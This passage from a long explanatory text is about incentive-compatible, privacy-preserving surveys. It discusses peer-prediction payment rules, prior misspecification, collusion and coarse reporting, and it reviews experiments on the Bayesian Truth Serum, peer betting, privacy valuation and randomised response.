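To prevent collusion among colleagues, the collector can divide the departments into two groups, calculate a noisy total for each, and pay professors in one group according to the share in the other. People who collude within a department then cannot affect their own payments. Each answer enters only one total, so ε stays the same, but the published share now contains two draws of noise, which raises the noise's standard deviation from 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Colluders spread across both groups could still gain. Han and colleagues suggest requiring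 workers to answer as soon as they see a task, but this won't help much with a diagnosis that people have known about for years.

### When the collector has the wrong prior

The payments depend on the prior only through the posterior gap Δ and the midpoint z, above which "yes" pays more than "no". In the example, z is 50 percent, and the collector assumes that a sick professor expects 66.7 percent of her colleagues to say "yes". The table shows what happens if she expects less, assuming that honesty costs her c·ε and that lying or staying out costs nothing.

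| Share of "yes" a sick professor expects | "Yes" pays | "No" pays | Largest c at which honesty is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | $7.28 | −$1.28 | $1,214 |
| 61.7% | $5.99 | $0.00 | $1,000 |
| 55% | $4.28 | $1.71 | $429 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| 45% | $1.71 | $4.28 | None |

An error of 5 percentage points therefore uses up the safety margin. If the error is larger, the most cautious sick professors below the threshold τ start to lie, and at 16.7 points even those who lose no privacy have no reason to be honest. The same limits apply in reverse to healthy professors who expect more than 33.3 percent.

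Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose professors think the condition is probably somewhat rare and start from a Beta(1, 2) prior, which has a mean of 33 percent instead of 50 percent. A sick professor then expects exactly half of her colleagues to be sick, so she has no reason to be honest, while a healthy one expects $9.42 for an honest "no".

Ghosh and colleagues' proof allows the expected value of m to differ from p1 or p0 by up to α for any reason, so if the prior accounts for 3 of the 5 points, only 2 percent of professors can be dishonest. The collector can widen this margin by using a larger α in the payment formula, without changing the α used to set ε and τ. A margin of 10 points would raise the expected total from $72,800 to about $105,000, and a margin of 15 points to about $330,000.

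*It Takes Two* (2024) proves a similar result for payments to people who check blockchain transactions. Its scheme can tolerate an error in the prior proportional to the margin by which honesty is the better choice.

The published share may not reveal that the prior is wrong. A uniform prior treats all shares as equally likely, so no published share would be surprising. Under a Beta(1, 19) prior, however, the probability that a disease affects more than 20 percent of people is only 1.4 percent, so a published share of 25 percent should raise doubts about the prior.

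A better test is an anonymous pilot, with blurred answers if necessary, in which people report their bit and the share of "yes" answers they expect. If the sick expect 55 percent on average and the healthy expect 30 percent, the collector can move z to 42.5 percent and set Δ to 25 points. But some people may be on the wrong side of z even when their group's average is not, so the collector should also look at the spread.

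*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) also describes two-stage methods that don't require a known prior, because people report their beliefs as well as their information.

### When people know more than "yes" or "no"

The theory assumes that a respondent's bit is all she knows about the others. That is reasonable if the question is whether a doctor has ever diagnosed her with a particular disease. It is less reasonable for "Do you drink too much?", because someone just above the limit and someone far above it both have to say "yes", even though they have different beliefs about their colleagues.

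*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that most equilibria fail in this situation. Its first example pays two graders for agreeing on whether an essay is good. Each grader's impression is the sum of the essay's quality and her own error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The collector asks graders to say "good" if their impression is above 0.1.

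A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "good", but she does better to say "bad" because she thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that another grader's impression is above the cutoff of 0.1. Once graders like her say "bad", the effective cutoff rises, and graders slightly above the new cutoff face the same choice. Eventually everyone says "bad". This problem doesn't show up in the usual analysis, which is based only on the average grader above the cutoff, who expects agreement 64 percent of the time. The only equilibrium with informative answers has a cutoff of exactly zero, and even there the slightest error starts the same drift.

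The private survey has the same weakness. Suppose professors' drinking follows this model, with a shared campus component in place of the essay's quality, and the question is whether they drink more than a cutoff of 1. About 24 percent do. On average, those above the cutoff expect 47 percent of their colleagues to be above it too, and those below it expect 17 percent, so the collector sets z at 32 percent, midway between the two. But a professor exactly at the cutoff expects 34 percent, so she and others slightly below it earn more by saying "yes".

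If everyone adjusts to this, the share of "yes" answers rises to 27 percent. Further rounds take it to 35, 52, 81 and finally more than 99 percent. These rounds could happen over repeated surveys, or in the minds of professors trying to work out what others will do. Setting z to 34 percent would make the intended cutoff an equilibrium, but any small error would still start a drift toward one answer or the other.

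Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule reverses this drift in the normal model, so pooling is unstable and an informative cutoff is stable. However, the only stable cutoff is the average, so half of all answers end up as "yes" whatever cutoff the collector announces. Frongillo and colleagues find the same for the determinant rule and for the small-group version of the Bayesian Truth Serum. When they skew the distribution, the equilibrium cutoff moves toward the longer tail, but the collector still cannot choose it.

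They fix this by asking for finer answers, such as "low", "medium" and "high", paying for them with the Correlated Agreement rule, and converting them to "yes" or "no" afterward. By adjusting the payments, the collector can make more cutoffs stable. The method requires several similar questions, so for a single sensitive question it is better to ask about a definite fact. A collector who cannot avoid a vague question could ask a random subset of people for the number of drinks instead. If the share above the limit differs greatly between the two versions, some people are probably not using the intended cutoff.

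### When people care about more than the average

Zhang and colleagues show how lying can appeal to someone who cares about more than her average score. In their example, which uses the Correlated Agreement rule with two questions, an honest respondent sometimes receives the lowest possible score. Someone who gives the same answer to both questions never does, although her average score is lower. A respondent who would lose the job if she received the lowest score might therefore prefer to lie.

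Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which, for every possible score, an honest respondent is at least as likely to get that score or higher as one who lies. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The lottery version of the professors' survey has this property because there is only one prize. For people who answer many yes-or-no questions, they propose the enforced-agreement mechanism.

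The collector decides in advance how many "yes" and "no" answers each person's final set will contain. If someone gives too many of one answer, a computer switches randomly chosen ones to the other answer until the set has the required number of each. Her score is then the number of questions on which her final answer matches another respondent's.

Suppose Alice's true answers to ten questions are two "yes" and eight "no". When her true answer is "yes", Bob's answer is "yes" 40 percent of the time. When hers is "no", his is "no" 90 percent of the time. If the collector gave Alice one point for each answer that matched Bob's, she would earn an average of 8.0 points by answering honestly and 8.4 by saying "no" ten times.

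Now suppose the collector enforces five of each. If Alice is honest, the computer changes three of her "no" answers to "yes". Her average is

5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 5.6.

If she says "no" ten times, the computer changes five answers at random. On average, one of her two true "yes" answers ends up as "no", and an extra true "no" ends up as "yes". Her average score falls to 5.0. Any lie that affects the final answers replaces agreement chances of 90 and 40 percent with chances of 60 and 10 percent. Because each chance is lower than the one it replaces, honesty gives her a better chance of reaching any given score, as well as a higher average.

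The proof requires that Bob be more likely to give an answer when it is also Alice's true answer. It covers only questions with two possible answers. With three or more, some lies can raise the chance of particular scores.

Enforcing equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers can make the score less informative. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, which is how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. In Alice's example, the computer invents three of the ten answers. If one true answer in seven is "yes" and there are many questions, enforcing equal numbers makes the score about 37 percent less sensitive than counting agreements. Enforcing the expected one in seven avoids this loss, but the collector needs to know that proportion.

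Turning an entire score into one lottery can be much worse. For a count of agreements on 100 questions, it makes the score ten times less sensitive. Holding a separate lottery for each group of questions recovers part of the lost sensitivity. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the dominant rules for yes-or-no questions, except when the two answers were almost equally common. In a simulation with 50 workers and 500 tasks, combining enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores also required the smallest total payment.

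None of this helps with a single question, where the lottery is still the best option. A collector who is unsure whether attitudes to risk matter can pay a random half of respondents in cash and the rest in lottery tickets. If the two halves report clearly different shares, at least one form of payment is distorting the answers.

### Checks before and after the survey

Before launch, the collector should:

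- Calculate what each professor would earn if everyone said "yes", if everyone said "no" and if everyone lied, and compare these sums with the payment for honesty.
- Check in a pilot that people with each answer expect shares on the correct side of z, with room to spare.
- Calculate how many people would have to collude, including the effect of privacy costs, and compare that number with the largest group whose members can easily talk to one another.
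- Replace any question that depends on a vague limit with one about a definite fact.

Once the answers are in, the collector should look for:

- A total that is unanimous or nearly so.
- Departments that all gave the same answer, or many answers submitted at almost the same time.
- A share that the prior made very unlikely.
- Different results from randomly chosen groups that saw different wordings or forms of payment.

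Acting on these signs can reveal private answers. For example, canceling a survey because the raw answers were unanimous would reveal everyone's answer. The collector should therefore base any visible decision on noisy figures and count the privacy loss from those figures toward ε.

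## What experiments with real respondents show

The proofs assume that respondents give whichever answer leaves them better off. To test this, a researcher needs to know the honest answer, which a collector of sensitive data doesn't have. Some experimenters solve this by assigning participants the private information they report on, asking about things that don't exist, or having people flip coins. Others ask real questions and treat a higher rate of embarrassing answers as a sign of honesty. This is weaker evidence, because people sometimes admit to things they haven't done.

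### Players who could see the payments

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, described in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited 1,988 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game about Halloween. A group of players visits a house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it is, and the clown pays the players according to their claims.

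Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of the others' past claims but could not talk to one another. Each player's bonus was the average of her payments over all rounds. The researchers tried four peer-prediction rules and paid a comparison group a flat 90 cents per round.

| Payment rule | Pay if everyone makes the same claim | Average pay if everyone is honest | Behavior by the end |
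|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with more for M&M's | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | 46% of groups all said M&M's |
| Agreement, with equal pay | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% of groups all said gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | No group settled on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | No group settled on honesty |
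| Flat fee | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Honesty was an equilibrium under all four peer-prediction rules. Under the equal-pay rule, for example, a player with M&M's who expected the others to be honest would earn 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 68 cents by lying. But at most about 5 percent of groups ended up honest under either agreement rule.

Part of this was learning, since players could see a group move toward one answer. But when M&M's paid more, a third of the players claimed to have M&M's in every round, including the first, so they had found the better-paid equilibrium before seeing anyone else's claims. With equal pay, groups favored gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55 percent of all candies).

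The results for the two four-player rules are relevant to the fines that Kong and colleagues proposed for unanimous answers. Both rules discouraged pooling, but players did not switch to honest answers. Under one rule, which paid only 15 cents for unanimity, fewer than 2 percent of groups ended up unanimous. Under the other, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they could not work out what to do. A collector who removes the reward for pooling may therefore still have to persuade people that answering honestly pays.

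The experiment put peer prediction at a greater disadvantage than a real survey would. Lehmann points out that many rounds made coordination easy and that telling the truth took no effort, which favored the flat fee. The instructions also presented false claims as perfectly acceptable. And because the players with a flat fee played alone, the payments may not explain the whole difference. However, the high rate of honesty under the flat fee may not carry over to a sensitive survey either, because a sick professor has a reason to hide an illness, while the players had no reason to hide a gummy bear.

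### Telling people that honesty pays

In most trials of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers tell respondents that an algorithm rewards honest answers, without showing them how the payments work. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to an old psychology technique in which researchers connect people to a fake lie detector. Such trials can show that the message changes behavior, but not that the payment formula does.

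In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec tested the message on 133 people, who said which of 72 names and technical terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of the items, so they could count false claims. In the truth-serum group, the top-scoring third won $25 each. In the control group, a random third won the same prize, and the researchers asked everyone to be honest. They also offered some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

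In the control group, the 10-cent offer led people to claim more invented items. People in the truth-serum group claimed about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, whether or not they had the offer. They took almost a minute longer to complete the questionnaire, so some of the improvement may have come from care rather than honesty.

Another of their experiments is more informative about the formula itself, because the researchers told respondents nothing about honesty and only showed them their scores as they went along. Respondents claimed fewer and fewer invented items during the survey. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the scores themselves affect behavior. The decline took many questions with feedback, however, and someone who answers one question about a diagnosis cannot learn this way.

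In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 percent tails. The control group reported 43 percent, and people who had read the truth-serum message reported 47 percent, so the message removed a little over half the distortion. The message also reduced exaggeration in a similar experiment with dice. Showing people their scores as well made no significant difference to the rolls they reported.

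Lehmann objects that coins and dice are unsuitable for testing such payments, because everyone already knows the odds. One person's coin flip gives no information about anyone else's, so in peer prediction the posterior gap is zero and the formula cannot reward truthful answers. The improvement probably came from the message. This is enough for a collector who only wants better data, but it doesn't support the theory.

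Lehmann's review describes several more trials of the message, with mixed results:

- When Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate, the average answer was 77 percent. It was 47 percent with the message, close to the 44 percent that people gave when they donated real money.
- In a study of votes on whether to fund a public good, 81 percent of people said they would vote to donate and 40 percent did so when the vote was real. The message reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and it affected only women and people without experience of such studies.
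- In a survey about health, well-being and language skills, the message made no difference to the answers. It did make people slightly less likely to accept an answer that the researchers had selected in advance.

Lehmann concludes that the message makes answers slightly but reliably more accurate. It also poses an ethical problem, because honesty pays best only if others are honest too, and a collector cannot truthfully guarantee that. Lehmann cites one study in which honest answers did not maximize people's expected payments. If researchers keep making the promise and respondents find out that it can be false, it may stop working.

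### When more admissions count as more honesty

An anonymous 2012 survey used the truth serum in asking psychologists at American universities whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Of the 5,964 psychologists who received it, 2,155 responded. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not pay people individually. Instead, they promised a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told the truth-serum group that more truthful answers would make the donation larger.

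| Practice | Admitted in control group | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some measured outcomes out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the differences for early stopping and for "predicted" findings remain statistically significant after correcting for testing ten practices at once. The increase was proportionally larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as expected if people had been hiding those more often. But nobody knows what the psychologists had really done. Nearly two-thirds of those who received the survey did not respond, and a third of those who started it did not finish, so the truth serum did not solve the problem of refusals.

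*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, from an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis were registered in advance. The researchers asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They predicted that the truth serum would lead more people to admit to such views, but agreement fell. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score was 25 with an ordinary fee and about 23 with the truth serum. Paying half of the bonus partway through, to show that the researchers kept their promises, did not help.

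The researchers suggest that the message may have made people more anxious to please them, but also that they may have misjudged which answers respondents found embarrassing. Without knowing the true answers, they cannot tell whether the truth serum made people less honest or more thoughtful. They also cite an earlier registered experiment that failed to reproduce a reported effect of the truth serum. These results should worry a collector who wants to measure attitudes, but they are less relevant to a question about a diagnosis, which has a definite true answer and an obvious embarrassing one.

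### Reports about oneself and about neighbors

The strongest field evidence comes from a study of 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, which Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) report in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*. The owners met in groups of about five neighbors, and each ranked everyone in the group, including herself, by measures such as profits and household income. The researchers compared these rankings with what the owners had reported about their own businesses and households in separate surveys.

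Half of the owners heard that the rankings would help decide who received a $100 grant. This weakened the correlation between rankings and outcomes by 30 to 34 percent, as people favored themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The researchers then paid some groups according to the small-group version of the truth serum. The payments made reports about other people considerably more accurate and reduced the favoritism toward family and friends, but did little to improve people's reports about themselves. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

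*Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) compared peer-based payments with payments that depended on checking the reports later, in an experiment with Indian farmers. Both improved farmers' reports about their neighbors to a similar degree, which is encouraging for collectors who cannot check answers. But a survey about AIDS or drinking asks people about themselves, and the payments in Amravati had little effect on answers of that kind. People know most about themselves, but they also have the most to gain from lying about themselves. Unlike the private survey, the Amravati experiment did not match its payments to that gain, so it does not show whether larger payments would have worked.

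### A bet that respondents can understand

Lehmann attributes much of the weak evidence to the complexity of the payment rules. Most are hard to explain to respondents, so researchers end up testing a reassuring message instead. He recommends developing simpler rules, which would be easier to test and use.

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested such a rule. The collector announces the share of "yes" answers that people expect beforehand. Saying "yes" is a bet that the actual share will be higher, and saying "no" is a bet that it will be lower. If the announced share is 30 percent, the actual share is 40 percent and the stakes are $10, everyone who said "yes" wins $1 and everyone who said "no" loses $1. If everyone gives the same answer, the collector cancels the bets and nobody earns anything.

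In the first experiment, people could do a tedious task to obtain a private clue before answering. Compared with a flat fee, paying for correct answers raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points. Peer betting produced nearly two-thirds of that increase without using the correct answers. According to Lehmann, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, the researchers explained the payments fully and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. The result is therefore evidence about the incentives themselves.

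The second experiment was a health survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, with questions such as whether respondents had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue the day before. The researchers used the previous week's rate as the announced share. More respondents admitted to breaking the guidelines with peer betting than with a flat fee, and the researchers ruled out that merely seeing the earlier rate had influenced the answers. The true answers were unknown, and the researchers describe such admissions as only mildly stigmatizing.

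Peer betting closely resembles the payment rule in Ghosh and colleagues' private survey. In the professors' example, a "yes" pays $3 plus $25.68 times the difference between the measured share and 50 percent, and a "no" pays $3 minus that amount. Peer betting drops the fixed $3 and the noise, and compares the share with people's prior expectation instead of the midpoint between the two forecasts. Under the uniform prior, the expectation and the midpoint are both 50 percent.

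When a disease is rare, honest answers earn sick and healthy professors different amounts. Under the Beta(1, 19) prior, the expected share of professors with the disease is 5 percent. A sick professor expects 9.5 percent, and a healthy one expects 4.8 percent. At stakes of $10, an honest "yes" would earn a sick professor 45 cents on average, while an honest "no" would earn a healthy one only about 2 cents. That may be enough for healthy professors, who have little reason to lie, but the stakes would have to be far higher to outweigh a serious loss of privacy for sick ones.

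Nobody appears to have tested the private survey on real respondents. Baillon and colleagues write that peer prediction with scoring rules has never been used in surveys because it is too hard to explain. Their experiments are the closest substitute for such a test, but they included no added noise, no payments for privacy loss and no question whose answer could end someone's career.

### What people charge for privacy

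Estimating the cost threshold τ makes sense only if people have a fairly stable price for their privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this by offering shoppers two kinds of gift card. The $10 card was anonymous, but the researchers could link purchases made with the $12 card to the shopper's name.

Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for the $12 card, and 52 percent kept the anonymous one. Others received the $12 card and could exchange it for the anonymous one, but only about 10 percent did. Both groups had the same choice, and shoppers were assigned to them at random. Yet the share who seemed to value anonymity at more than $2 was about five times as large among those who started with the anonymous card.

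Respondents in a sensitive survey start with their information private, and the collector asks them to give up some of that privacy. A pilot should therefore ask how much people would accept for their information, because asking how much they would pay to protect it would probably make τ far too low.

The collector also needs to know more than the average price, because τ depends on the most cautious people. If a pilot offers a price to randomly chosen people, 59 in a row must accept for the collector to be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the population would. The same confidence about 99.9 percent of the population requires about 3,000 acceptances in a row. The collector has to count people who ignore the invitation as refusals. The pilot also has to ask for data that the collector can check, such as access to a medical record, because people who can lie may accept far less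 than they would require to reveal the truth.

The models also assume that the price falls as ε falls. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Mary Anne Smart and colleagues studied this in *What Are the Chances?* (2023), a survey experiment that presented 963 people with hypothetical situations. People understood the protection better when it was explained as odds than when they read standard descriptions that left out ε. People who were told about ε were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker.

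This supports the idea that people can respond to ε if someone explains it. It does not show that halving ε halves the price, as the linear model implies, or cuts it to a quarter, as the belief-based model implies. The professors' survey, with an ε of 0.006, would also require people to judge a very small risk. Some respondents may treat it as no risk, and others may refuse whatever the number is. A collector who relies on the formula β = ετ should therefore test prices at the ε the survey will use, rather than at a larger ε and scaling down.

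### Whether noise makes people more honest

Warner left experiments with randomised response to other researchers. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined six studies in which researchers knew each person's true answer, for example from official records. On average, 38 percent of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 49 percent with other ways of asking.

Later tests of randomised response have had mixed results. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion, and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions greatly understated the votes against the measure, while randomised response came much closer. But when Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer interviewed people in Germany who had been convicted of crimes, about 60 percent admitted it with randomised response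 and about 58 percent when asked directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Noise can even make the answers worse. In nine experiments, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that people with nothing to hide worried that a random "yes" would look like a confession, so they disobeyed the instructions and said "no". With Warner's spinner set to p = 0.75, about 25 percent of people should say "yes" even if nobody has the disease. If only 20 percent do, the collector doubles that figure, subtracts 50 points and estimates a prevalence of −10 percent. Some of the experiments' estimates were negative.

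Surveys can also wrongly count people as having a sensitive trait, and this error is harder to notice. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann (2017) tested the crosswise model, a newer form of randomised response in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. They asked about traits that almost nobody has, and a substantial number of people appeared to have them, probably because they had misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. Researchers who assume that more admissions mean more honest answers would mistake these errors for evidence that the method works.

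Such errors matter most for rare conditions. If 5 percent of professors have a disease and 3 percent of the healthy ones are mistakenly counted as having it, the estimate rises to almost 8 percent even if every sick professor is honest. The collector can estimate the size of this error by adding a question about something that almost no respondent has experienced.

In all these studies, respondents add the noise themselves. Respondents in the private survey may find a direct question easier to follow than a spinner, and they don't have to worry about giving a random "yes". But they have to trust the collector's promise to protect their answers, and experiments with spinners cannot show how many people would.
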